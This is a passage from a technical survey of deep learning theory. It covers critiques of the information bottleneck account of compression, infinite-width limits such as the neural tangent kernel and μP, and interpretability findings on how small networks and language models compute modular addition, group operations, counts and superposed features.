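As the weight grows, which typically happens during training, the measured information rises from 1 bit to 3 and then falls back to 1. It falls because tanh saturates: it is almost flat for large inputs, so it squeezes the activations together near −1 and 1. But the eight inputs produce eight different activations at each of these weights, so the true information is always 3 bits. The next layer receives the exact activations, not the bins. The measured information also depends on the bin width, and at w = 2 it is 1.8 bits with bins of width 0.01.

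Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the same is true of the original experiment. With 4,096 equally likely input patterns, the true mutual information between the input and each tanh layer is 12 bits throughout training, for all but a negligible set of weights. If the input can vary continuously, it is infinite. The changes that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted were therefore not changes in mutual information.

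### The objections of Saxe and colleagues

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, analysed a one-unit model much like this example and then tested the theory's main claims on larger networks. Using the original code, they reproduced the compression phase with tanh. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, information about the input kept rising in all the ReLU layers. The example behaves the same way. With ReLU(wx) and bins of width 0.25, the measured information rises from 0 bits at w = 0.05 to 2 bits at w = 0.25, and is still 2 bits at w = 2 because large positive activations spread out instead of bunching together.

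They also studied linear networks, for which they could calculate the information exactly after assuming some noise in the hidden layer. These networks did not compress, and they generalised well in one setting and badly in another. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed but still overfitted. Compression is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

The assumed noise also creates a problem, because networks that compute the same function can differ in measured information. Suppose a hidden unit computes h = wx and the output is h/w, so the network always returns x. If x is normally distributed with variance 1 and the noise added to h also has variance 1, the measured information is ½ log2(1 + w²). This is 0.5 bits for w = 1 and 1.7 bits for w = 3, although both networks generalise identically.

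To test whether noise in training causes compression, Saxe and colleagues calculated every gradient from the full dataset, which removes the noise. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before. This is the clearest failure under the five tests for analogies, since an intervention that removed the supposed cause left the effect in place. They also found a flaw in the argument. The weights are random in the sense that they vary between training runs, but the information in a layer is how much it reveals about the input for one fixed set of weights. In the example, w might end up as 2 in one run and −2 in another, but this uncertainty doesn't affect how much either unit reveals about x.

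Their last experiment partly supports the intuition behind the theory. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that did not. The network's information about the irrelevant inputs eventually fell, but this happened while it was fitting the relevant ones, not in a later phase. Its total information about the input never fell, so a plot of the total would not have shown the compression.

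Tishby's side replied that Saxe and colleagues had estimated the information incorrectly. The objection has some merit, because Saxe's results for ReLU depend on the choice of bins or noise. But the original measurements depended on such a choice too, so the objection does not make them more reliable.

### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues removed this ambiguity by adding random noise to every hidden unit, both in training and in use. The information about the input is then finite and is a property of the network, not of the measuring procedure. A little noise does not change the network much. Their digit classifier made about 50 errors on the validation images with or without it.

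In a noisy version of the original tanh network, the information did fall during training, because inputs of the same class moved closer together in the hidden layers until the noise made them hard to tell apart. The binned measurements followed this clustering closely. Earlier researchers had therefore observed a real change in their networks, but a geometric one. In the eight-number example, the activations of the positive inputs span a range of 0.52 at w = 0.25 and only 0.04 at w = 2.

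Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the network with a constraint on its weights that kept most units from saturating. Compression almost disappeared, but accuracy on new data was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. This result comes from only one small network, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that compression is necessary. They also found that a noisy linear network compressed as its activations formed clusters and passed into narrower layers, which limits what Saxe and colleagues concluded about nonlinearities.

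Later work has also found compression in ReLU networks. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Gabrié and colleagues showed that it can happen when the input contains both relevant and irrelevant information, and a 2023 study found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image classifier.

### Networks with finite information

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, needed neither bins nor added noise because the hidden units they measured output only 0 or 1. A layer's information about the input then equals the entropy of its activation patterns. Estimating that entropy still takes a lot of data. Twenty units can produce more than a million patterns, and with 10,000 images the estimate cannot exceed log2(10,000), or 13.3 bits, even if the true entropy is higher. They therefore concentrated on layers of ten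 units or fewer.

They trained 375 networks on four datasets. In a large majority of the experiments, information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak. In one digit classifier, it fell to just above log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer had nearly reduced the images to ten patterns, one for each digit. But the peak often came at the start of training, when random weights produce random patterns, so many of these declines do not match the original sequence of fitting followed by compression.

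They also compared the final information with accuracy on new images, across networks of the same general design. A negative correlation means that the more compressed networks were more accurate. These are five of their results for the last hidden layer.

| Images | Network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Fully connected | −0.76 |
| Handwritten digits | Fully connected, with a narrow middle layer | 0.78 |
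| Clothing | Fully connected, with a narrow layer near the end | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5, a convolutional network | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 with other layer widths | 0.49 |

Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that the sign varies because a layer can discard useful information as easily as useless information. In the eight-number example, a layer that records only whether the number is positive and one that records only whether its absolute value exceeds 2 both retain 1 bit about the input, but the second is useless for predicting the label. The amount of compression alone therefore cannot explain generalisation.

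### What researchers still defend

These experiments contradict the claims that every deep network has a separate compression phase, that noise in training causes this phase, and that generalisation requires it. They also remove support for the explanation of why depth speeds up training, because it relies on the same random wandering.

A weaker claim about generalisation has better support. In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) proved upper bounds on generalisation error that tighten as a network keeps less unnecessary information. They describe controlling this information as one way to control the error, but "not the only or necessary way". In many of their experiments, the amount of unnecessary information was correlated with the error, which fits the theory but does not by itself establish causation.

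Schwartz-Ziv has moved some way towards the geometric view. His thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), reprints the two-phase claim. But *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review he co-wrote, calls the findings on compression inconsistent and cites work that equates the fall in information with geometric compression. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) instead rebuilds the theory around synergy, the information that several inputs provide only in combination. The standard example is XOR, where either input alone gives no information about the output but the two together determine it.

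Others still defend the two-phase account. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) compares the timing of compression with that of grokking, and *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the theory to the training of language models. Such work has to show that its results do not depend on how it estimates the information.

The bottleneck is easier to defend as a training goal than as a description of ordinary training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a bottleneck term to the loss of networks that make predictions through human-readable concepts. Whether this helps in practice does not depend on whether ordinary training compresses anything. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) found both phases in a network trained with such a term, so it is weak evidence about networks trained without one.

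Even an accurate measurement of information would not reveal what a unit does. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible change, so a layer that stores h1 and h2 from the absolute-difference network has the same mutual information as one that stores their sum and difference. Yet h1 has a definite function in its network, even though other networks compute the same result without it. The huge number of equally good networks therefore doesn't support Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's conclusion that interpreting single neurons "can be meaningless".

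## Infinitely wide networks

Researchers who apply a theory from the physics of magnets or from information theory have to check whether its terms fit a network. To take a limit, they instead start from the network's own equations and simplify them by letting a quantity, such as the number of units in a layer, grow without bound. No real network has infinitely many units, but researchers can measure how quickly networks approach the limit as they get wider.

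A network with random weights becomes more predictable as it gets wider, just as an opinion poll becomes more reliable with a larger sample. The output of one random unit is unpredictable, but the average over ten thousand such units hardly varies.

### The tangent kernel

Take a network with one input x, m hidden units without a nonlinearity, and the output

f(x) = (1/√m) · (a1w1 + a2w2 + … + amwm) · x.

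The weight wi leads into unit i and ai leads out of it. Every weight starts as an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The products aiwi are as likely to be negative as positive, so their sum is typically about √m in size, and dividing by √m keeps the output about as large as x. The output changes with the weights at the rates

∂f/∂ai = wi x/√m and ∂f/∂wi = ai x/√m.

Suppose gradient flow trains the network on one example, x with the right answer y, and the loss is ½(f(x) − y)². Each weight then moves at a rate of y − f(x) times its own derivative. This also changes the output at any other input x′. Adding up the effects of all the weights gives

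df(x′)/dt = K(x, x′) · (y − f(x)), where
K(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂θp · ∂f(x′)/∂θp = x x′ · (1/m) Σ (ai² + wi²).

The first sum runs over all the weights θp. K, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much learning about x changes the output at x′. In this network, K is x x′ times an average over the units, which has an expected value of 2. The average is typically within about 0.2 of 2 with 100 units, and within about 0.02 with 10,000. Wide networks therefore start with almost the same kernel, whatever their random weights.

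The kernel also hardly changes during training. Each weight moves by an amount of order 1/√m, because each derivative contains the factor 1/√m. The same factor scales the effect of that movement on the output, so each weight changes the output by an amount of order 1/m. But there are 2m weights, and together they can still change the output enough to fit the example. For the example x = 1, y = 2, one can calculate the changes exactly, because gradient flow keeps K² − 4f²/m constant. In the table, the output starts at 0 and K(1, 1) starts at 2.

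| Hidden units | Typical change in a weight | K(1, 1) after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 2.83 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.0004 |

The output rises from 0 to 2 in all three networks.

### Training with a fixed kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel of a fully connected network of any depth approaches a limit as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, and stays at that limit during training. The limit depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and how the random starting weights are scaled. The proof requires a smooth nonlinearity, which excludes ReLU, and takes the layer widths to infinity one after another rather than all at once.

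This helps to explain why gradient descent succeeds. The loss can have saddles and poor minima as a function of the weights, but the squared error is a simple bowl as a function of the outputs. With a fixed kernel, the outputs move down this bowl until the error is zero, provided that every possible pattern of errors on the training data leads to some correction. Jacot and colleagues proved that this condition holds for networks with at least one hidden layer if all input vectors have the same length and the nonlinearity is not a polynomial. The spin-glass argument reached a weaker conclusion and relied on the assumption that paths through the network are independent.

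The kernel also determines the order in which the network learns. The error is a sum of components, each of which shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt) with its own rate λ. For 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found the three largest rates to be 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first component therefore halves in about 15 units of time, the second in 642 and the third in 889. They suggest that the slowest components are typically the noisier ones, which would be a reason to stop training early.

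At the end of training, an infinitely wide network whose output started at zero computes

f(x) = k(x) · K⁻¹ · y,

where y lists the right answers for the training examples, k(x) lists the kernel between x and each of those examples, and K is the matrix of kernels between the examples themselves. Every output is thus a weighted sum of the training answers. In the linear network there is only one example, and the formula gives 2x · 1/2 · 2 = 2x. Statisticians already knew this method as kernel regression.

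Jacot and colleagues tested the theory on ReLU networks of finite width. After 200 training steps, the kernel had visibly grown in networks with 500 units per layer but had barely changed in networks with 10,000. Even networks with only 50 units per layer, trained on four points, gave outputs close to the predicted distribution. To the researchers' surprise, narrower networks seemed to learn faster, perhaps because their kernels grow. The kernel of the four-unit network in the table also grows, by 41%, and this speeds up learning by the same proportion.

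### Lazy training

The main objection to this limit is that individual hidden units learn almost nothing. With 10,000 units, a typical weight in the linear network changes by 0.01, so each unit computes nearly the same random feature after training as before. Jacot and colleagues point out that the small changes matter collectively and that the lower layers contribute to learning. But a very wide network trained this way could learn the absolute difference |x1 − x2| without any unit learning to compute how much x1 exceeds x2.

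In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat and colleagues (2018) called this behaviour lazy and showed that it doesn't depend on width. Essentially any model with adjustable parameters can train lazily if its output starts near zero and the developer multiplies that output by a large factor α. The weights then need to move only by an amount of order 1/α to change the output by 1. A straight-line approximation of this change has an error of order α · (1/α)² = 1/α, which disappears as α grows.

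Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment that shows the difference between rich and lazy training within a single architecture. They trained a network with 200 ReLU units to imitate one with three. In rich training, with α = 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. In lazy training, with α = 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

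Linearised networks, which follow the straight-line approximation throughout training, also often need more data than real networks do. Suppose the right answer depends on 100 inputs only through the square of one weighted sum of them. A general quadratic formula in 100 inputs has 5,050 second-order coefficients. The limiting kernel treats all directions in the input space alike, so it does not favour formulas that involve only one direction and would need on the order of thousands of examples. A network that can align its units with the right direction needs to learn only about 100 numbers, the weights in that sum. Theorists have proved advantages of this kind for several simplified tasks.

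### A limit in which features change

The features do change in another infinite-width limit, which comes from dividing the linear network's output by m instead of √m and multiplying the learning rate by m. The derivative ∂f/∂ai is then wi x/m, and the larger learning rate cancels the 1/m, so the change in each weight doesn't shrink with width. In the same example, a typical weight changes by 0.83, and the kernel, with the learning rate included, rises from 2 to 4.47. These figures are the same at every width, given the same starting output and kernel.

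A deep network needs a suitable scaling for every layer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, explain why the usual settings fail with a linear network of n hidden units. Its input weights ui start with variance 1, its output weights vi start with variance 1/n, and both have a learning rate of 1. After one step, the output at x = 1 contains the term

θ · (u1² + u2² + … + un²) ≈ θn,

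where θ depends on the size of the error. This term is about 128θ in a network with 128 units and 8,192θ in one with 8,192. A lower learning rate would keep it under control, but then the input weights would hardly learn.

Their solution is the maximal update parameterisation, or μP. In this example, the output weights start with variance 1/n² and have a learning rate of 1/n, while the input weights have a learning rate of n. The term above and the corresponding term for the output weights both become about θ. In transformers, μP also changes attention, which compares two lists of d numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Developers usually divide the sum by √d. This suits unrelated lists, because 100 unrelated products of size 1 typically add up to about 10. Training makes the lists related, so the sum can approach 100, which is why μP divides by d instead.

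According to Simon and colleagues, the mathematics behind μP shows that as the width grows, every scaling that neither blows up nor becomes trivial makes the features either freeze, as in the tangent-kernel limit, or evolve, as under μP.

### Learning rates from small models

Under μP, a learning rate that works well on a small model should also work well on a large one. Yang and colleagues tested this on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. They tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters and used the best one to train BERT-large. Its test loss was 1.683, compared with 1.731 under the settings its developers had published. Copying settings from the small model without μP made training diverge.

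They also searched for settings on a 40-million-parameter model and used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The search took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model they trained with the original settings. The settings may not account for the whole difference, because the second model mistakenly used a different form of attention and the two runs used different numerical precision. The comparison also doesn't show that the transferred learning rate was the best one for the large model.

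Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, tested that directly by training transformers of four sizes at several learning rates. The table gives their validation losses under μP. The developer chooses the base learning rate, and μP adjusts it for width.

| Parameters | Base rate 1/256 | Base rate 1/64 | Base rate 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 3.791 | 3.766 | 3.814 |
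| 40 million | 3.016 | 2.983 | 3.004 |
| 600 million | 2.513 | 2.459 | 2.466 |
| 10 billion | 2.238 | 2.167 | 2.169 |

A base learning rate of 1/64 was best at every model size, though at 10 billion parameters it was only slightly better than 1/16. In a finer search, the best rate drifted slightly with width. In a separate experiment with the standard settings, the best learning rate fell from 1/64 at width 128 to 1/1,024 at width 2,048. Training the wider model at 1/64 gave a loss of 7.247, compared with 2.738 at its own best rate.

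Transfer failed in some of Lingle's other tests, for instance with a common form of weight decay. The most puzzling failure occurred with the usual division by √d in attention. Lingle kept d the same at every width, so dividing by √d instead of d only changed the attention scores by a constant factor, which in theory should not matter. Yet the best learning rate for the narrowest model was not the best for the wider ones. It transferred again when Lingle used higher numerical precision and averaged over three runs, which suggests that rounding and chance can matter in narrow networks.

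The successes are also not fully explained. Yang and colleagues point out that the small model must be wide enough that its best learning rate no longer changes with width, but its loss must still improve with width, or there would be no reason to train the large model. Lingle's table shows both, since the best rate stays the same while the loss falls from 3.766 to 2.167. A proof that everything settles at infinite width does not explain why the learning rate settles so much sooner than the loss. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that real networks are far narrower than their datasets are large. They also cite evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly and approximately determine the best settings, which may begin to explain the difference.

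Many theorists believe that practical networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has made it precise or proved it. A benefit of finite size that developers could not get in any other way would refute it. One experiment by Yang and colleagues fits the hypothesis. They trained transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768 under μP, running each width only once, and the wider ones did at least as well throughout training except for a brief period.

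### Gradient flow with a curvature penalty

The width limits do not remove the learning rate, and gradient flow no longer describes training accurately when the steps are large enough to make the weights oscillate. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2024) correct gradient flow for these oscillations.

The loss ½ · p · (q² − 1), with two parameters p and q, shows how this works. Its curvature in the direction of q is p. Starting from p = 20 and q = 1, gradient descent with learning rate η = 0.1 moves q back and forth between 1 and −1 while p stays at 20. This equals 2/η, the value at which the curvature of real networks typically stops rising. Gradient flow from the same point would take q to 0 and let p grow without limit. The average of q is 0 in both cases, but gradient flow misses the effect of q², which averages 1 during the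 oscillation and keeps p from growing.

One can restore this effect by following the average position and adding a penalty to the loss:

dθ/dt = −∇( L(θ) + ½ σ² S(θ) ).

Here S is the largest curvature and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation, which is held constant when taking the gradient. In the example, the loss pushes p up at a rate of ½ and the penalty pushes it down at the same rate, so p stays at 20. The formula covers one oscillating direction. Cohen and colleagues derived such flows for several optimisers and found that they accurately predict long training runs of neural networks.

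This is a stronger test than checking whether two curves look roughly alike, because the flow has to match the path of a particular network's weights. The method also has well-documented limits. Calculating the flow takes so much computation that it is feasible only for small networks and datasets. The method is less accurate at very large learning rates, works better with squared error than with the loss most classifiers use, and may not work with ReLU. Simon and colleagues add that the results concern training on the full dataset at every step. Nobody has fully extended them to the small random batches that developers normally use.

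### What the limits say about one trained network

The formula for the limiting kernel does not depend on the training labels, and μP adjusts the learning rate for width in the same way whether a model learns English or chess. Lingle could therefore use the smallest model to find a good learning rate for the largest without learning anything about what the largest would learn.

The lazy limit explains individual outputs, since each one is a sum of training answers with known weights. This may be useful for some real models. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models behave almost like linearised networks during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a task. If so, a researcher could use the gradients at the start of fine-tuning to estimate how training on one document would change the model's answer to an unrelated question. The estimate would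 show how the new data affects the output, but not which internal features produce it.

Theories of rich training are more relevant to internal parts. They can describe how units gather around the directions that matter for a task, as in the network that imitated three ReLU units. But the researchers chose those three directions themselves, and nobody has a list of the directions that matter for photographs or text. These theories also usually describe the whole population of units rather than the role of each one. Even a theory that predicted every final weight would only give researchers numbers they can already read from the trained network, and they would still have to interpret them.

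## Fourier analysis, groups and geometry inside trained networks

Researchers have interpreted the weights of some small trained networks and found recognisable mathematics in them. They claim that such a network calculates particular sines and cosines, not that it resembles a magnet or a gas. They can test the claim by removing those sines and cosines.

### Adding on a circle

In addition modulo 5, the numbers start again at 0 after 4, like the hours on a clock, so 3 + 4 is 2. To study grokking, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. They concluded that it works in three steps:

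1. It turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. It combines the points for a and b into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

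With modulus 5 and k = 1, each number is 72 degrees further round the circle than the last. The numbers 3 and 4 lie at 216 and 288 degrees, which add up to 504, the same direction as 144 degrees, where 2 lies. The scores cos(2π(7 − c)/5) are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With modulus 113, a single frequency separates the answers poorly, because the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours on the circle score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

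The evidence in the weights comes from a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies are significant in the weights that encode the input numbers, and the later parts of the network use five of those six. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five, reproduce the weights from the hidden units to the outputs with less than 0.55% error.

The activations also fit the proposed algorithm, which implies that ten particular weighted sums of the hidden units should each equal the sine or cosine of some w(a + b), up to a constant factor. That single sine or cosine accounted for 93–98% of the variance in each sum.

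Nanda and colleagues then removed parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions from the hidden layer, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 of a network that gave all 113 answers equal probability. These results are hard to explain unless the network depends on the waves.

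A different task may need a different transform. Networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime had seemed to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a transform suited only to addition. Modulo 5, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³. To multiply 3 by 4, one can add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. The powers of 2 repeat every four steps, so an exponent of 5 is equivalent to 1, and the answer is 2¹ = 2. With the numbers ordered by exponent, the networks again use only a few frequencies. Researchers who find no pattern may therefore just be using the wrong coordinates.

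### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. They concluded that an ordinary transformer uses the algorithm above, which they call the clock. This algorithm requires multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb), which attention makes possible. A transformer with constant attention weights learned a different method.

It takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The line from the centre through the midpoint lies at half the total angle w(a + b), so the network still has to double the angle. For this, it can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLU units, as the small network for |x1 − x2| shows. Zhong and colleagues call this method the pizza, because the answer depends on which slice of the disc contains the midpoint. The score for c is approximately

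|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which lets us tell the two algorithms apart. Modulo 5, all three sums in the table equal 2.

| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

In the network with constant attention, the score for the right answer depended strongly on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. This dependence was much weaker in the ordinary transformer. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its outputs. The clock formula still accounted for about 75%, so even a wrong formula can fit fairly well.

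The pizza formula also predicts mistakes. On a circle of twelve numbers, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, but their sums differ. As predicted, when Zhong and colleagues restricted the pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular values of a − b. With three circles, which fail at different values of a − b, its accuracy reached 91.4%.

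Many networks may use neither method. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They downloaded the clock and pizza networks and examined the numbers entering the hidden units. In both, the inputs for a given frequency formed a nearly flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. They argue that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. Their proof assumes that each hidden unit receives the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b. Earlier measurements support this assumption as an approximation.

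*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both networks in the same way, as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, the theorem implies that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number is 8. Each frequency likewise narrows down the answer, and several together identify it.

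The two networks still differ in how their scores depend on a − b. Whether they use different algorithms depends on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires that detail, but the shared description is enough to explain why several frequencies are better than one.

### Representations or cosets

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with an associative rule for combining two elements, an element that changes nothing, and a way to undo every element. Another group, S5, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, combined by carrying out one rearrangement after another. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the task of combining these rearrangements, points out that the test pairs contain no new elements, only new combinations, so a network can generalise only by learning the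 rule.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks trained to combine two elements of a group do so with representations. In mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every element a, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. On this account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of its diagonal entries.

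The simplest matrices for S5 are five-by-five and rearrange five coordinates. The trace is then the number of objects that end up where they started after undoing c and then applying ab. If c is correct, all five stay in place. Otherwise at most three do, because no rearrangement moves only one object. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

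The main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied used two representations, whose traces accounted for 84.8% of the variance in its 120 outputs. Removing the hidden layer's ρ(ab) component for the more important representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the components for ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. A coset, in the simplest case, is the set of all rearrangements that move a certain object to a certain position. Suppose a unit checks whether ab, with b applied first, moves object 1 to position 5. This happens when b moves object 1 to a position whose contents a then moves to position 5. The unit receives one number for the position b moves object 1 to, and another for the position whose contents a moves to position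 5. If both are position 2, the numbers might be −2 and 2. The numbers cancel exactly when the two positions match, so if the unit is active, ab does not move object 1 to position 5. Units that check all 25 combinations of object and position can together identify the rearrangement.

This account also explains why the traces fit the outputs. Stander and colleagues argue that the network in effect counts the cosets that ab and c share. In the simplest case, this count is the number of objects that ab and c move to the same position, which equals the trace. Both accounts can therefore fit the same outputs, so telling them apart requires examining the hidden layer.

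Most of the evidence there favours cosets. In the vast majority of units, the contribution from each input took only a few distinct values and hardly varied within a coset, which the matrix account does not predict. Stander and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the absolute value in 128 trained networks. Under their account this should help, because what matters is whether the two inputs' contributions cancel, and ReLU outputs zero for negative sums as well as for zero. Accuracy stayed at 100%, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for a one-dimensional representation, where matrix multiplication is ordinary multiplication.

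Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found a structure missing from both accounts. For S5, the structure can be a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions that one of the representations permutes. Each unit's response to *a* is the product of a fixed vector with one of these five, so it can take only five values. This explains why Stander and colleagues found constant values within cosets, and why Chughtai and colleagues found units that each belong to a single representation.

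They tested the explanations by turning them into computer programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network. If an explanation captures the mechanism, the program shouldn't need to try every pair of inputs. Their programs ran three times as fast as trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the S5 networks. They couldn't obtain a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. An explanation that gives no useful guarantee leaves something about the network unaccounted for, though it may still be correct.

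*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) offers a reason for part of this structure. It proves that under gradient flow, each unit almost always ends up with a single irreducible representation, meaning one that does not split into smaller ones. But Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S5, varying only the random starting point, and found that the networks learned different sets of representations. Analyzing one network therefore shows which components another could use, but not which ones it does use.

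### Numbers in language models

Language models also seem to use circles for arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three models with six to eight billion parameters represent each number as a point on a generalised helix. The helix combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The numbers 37 and 47 share a position on the first three circles but differ by 36 degrees on the fourth and by 10 along the line.

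"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models represent numbers on a helix and add by rotating its circles, as in the clock algorithm. Patching in points from a fitted helix instead of the full activations recovered much of the effect on the answers. The helix has nine coordinates, while a layer of GPT-J, one of the models, has 4,096 activations. However, the paper does not establish exactly how the units carry out the rotation. The experiments support the helix as a description of what the models store more strongly than they support the clock as a description of how the models add.

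Lindsey and colleagues described addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku as using two paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. Their account doesn't use helices, but it may be compatible with one that does, since the line in a helix can represent approximate size and the circle of period 10 can represent the last digit.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, studied a counting task in the same model in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. To continue a text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict when a line will end. It represents the number of characters in the current line as a position on a curve in a few dimensions. On a suitable curve, a weighted sum of activations can single out a count in the middle by being largest there, whereas on a straight line it would always be largest at one end.

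The curve also has ripples, which help distinguish neighbouring counts for the same reason that the addition network needs several frequencies. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to one for the line width, so the two align when the line is nearly full. Intervening on the few dimensions that contain the count changed the model's line-break predictions.

This account covers how the model determines when to end a line, but not what it writes on the line. Gurnee and colleagues also describe the same calculation with sparse features, each active over a range of counts. Each feature corresponds to a section of the curve, so both descriptions are of the same mechanism.

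### More features than dimensions

A network may need to represent more features than it has units. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the solution, superposition, as encoding the features in nearly orthogonal directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a small network that compresses its inputs x and then tries to reconstruct them:

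h = Wx
x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Suppose there are two features but only one hidden dimension, with weights of 1 and −1 and no bias. The input (1, 0) gives h = 1, and the output is ReLU(1, −1) = (1, 0), which is correct. The output for (0, 1) is also correct. With (1, 1), the features cancel and the output is (0, 0). If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are present in only one input in 10,000. Superposition is therefore a good solution when features are rare.

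Five features in two dimensions can form a regular pentagon. Each feature has an overlap of 1 with itself, 0.31 with its two neighbors and −0.81 with the other two, which are the same numbers as the scores for addition modulo 5. ReLU removes the negative overlaps, and a suitable bias removes the overlaps of 0.31. In three dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found four features at the corners of a tetrahedron, and eight at the corners of a square antiprism, which is a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees and its proportions adjusted.

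"Toy Models of Superposition" compares the arrangement of features in a network with the physics problem of how electric charges arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel each other. Four charges form a tetrahedron and eight form a square antiprism, so the comparison predicts specific shapes. However, the network's loss penalises interference between features, and ReLU makes negative overlaps almost harmless, whereas charges always repel. The two problems share some solutions, but anyone looking for the best arrangement in a new case should calculate it from the network's loss.

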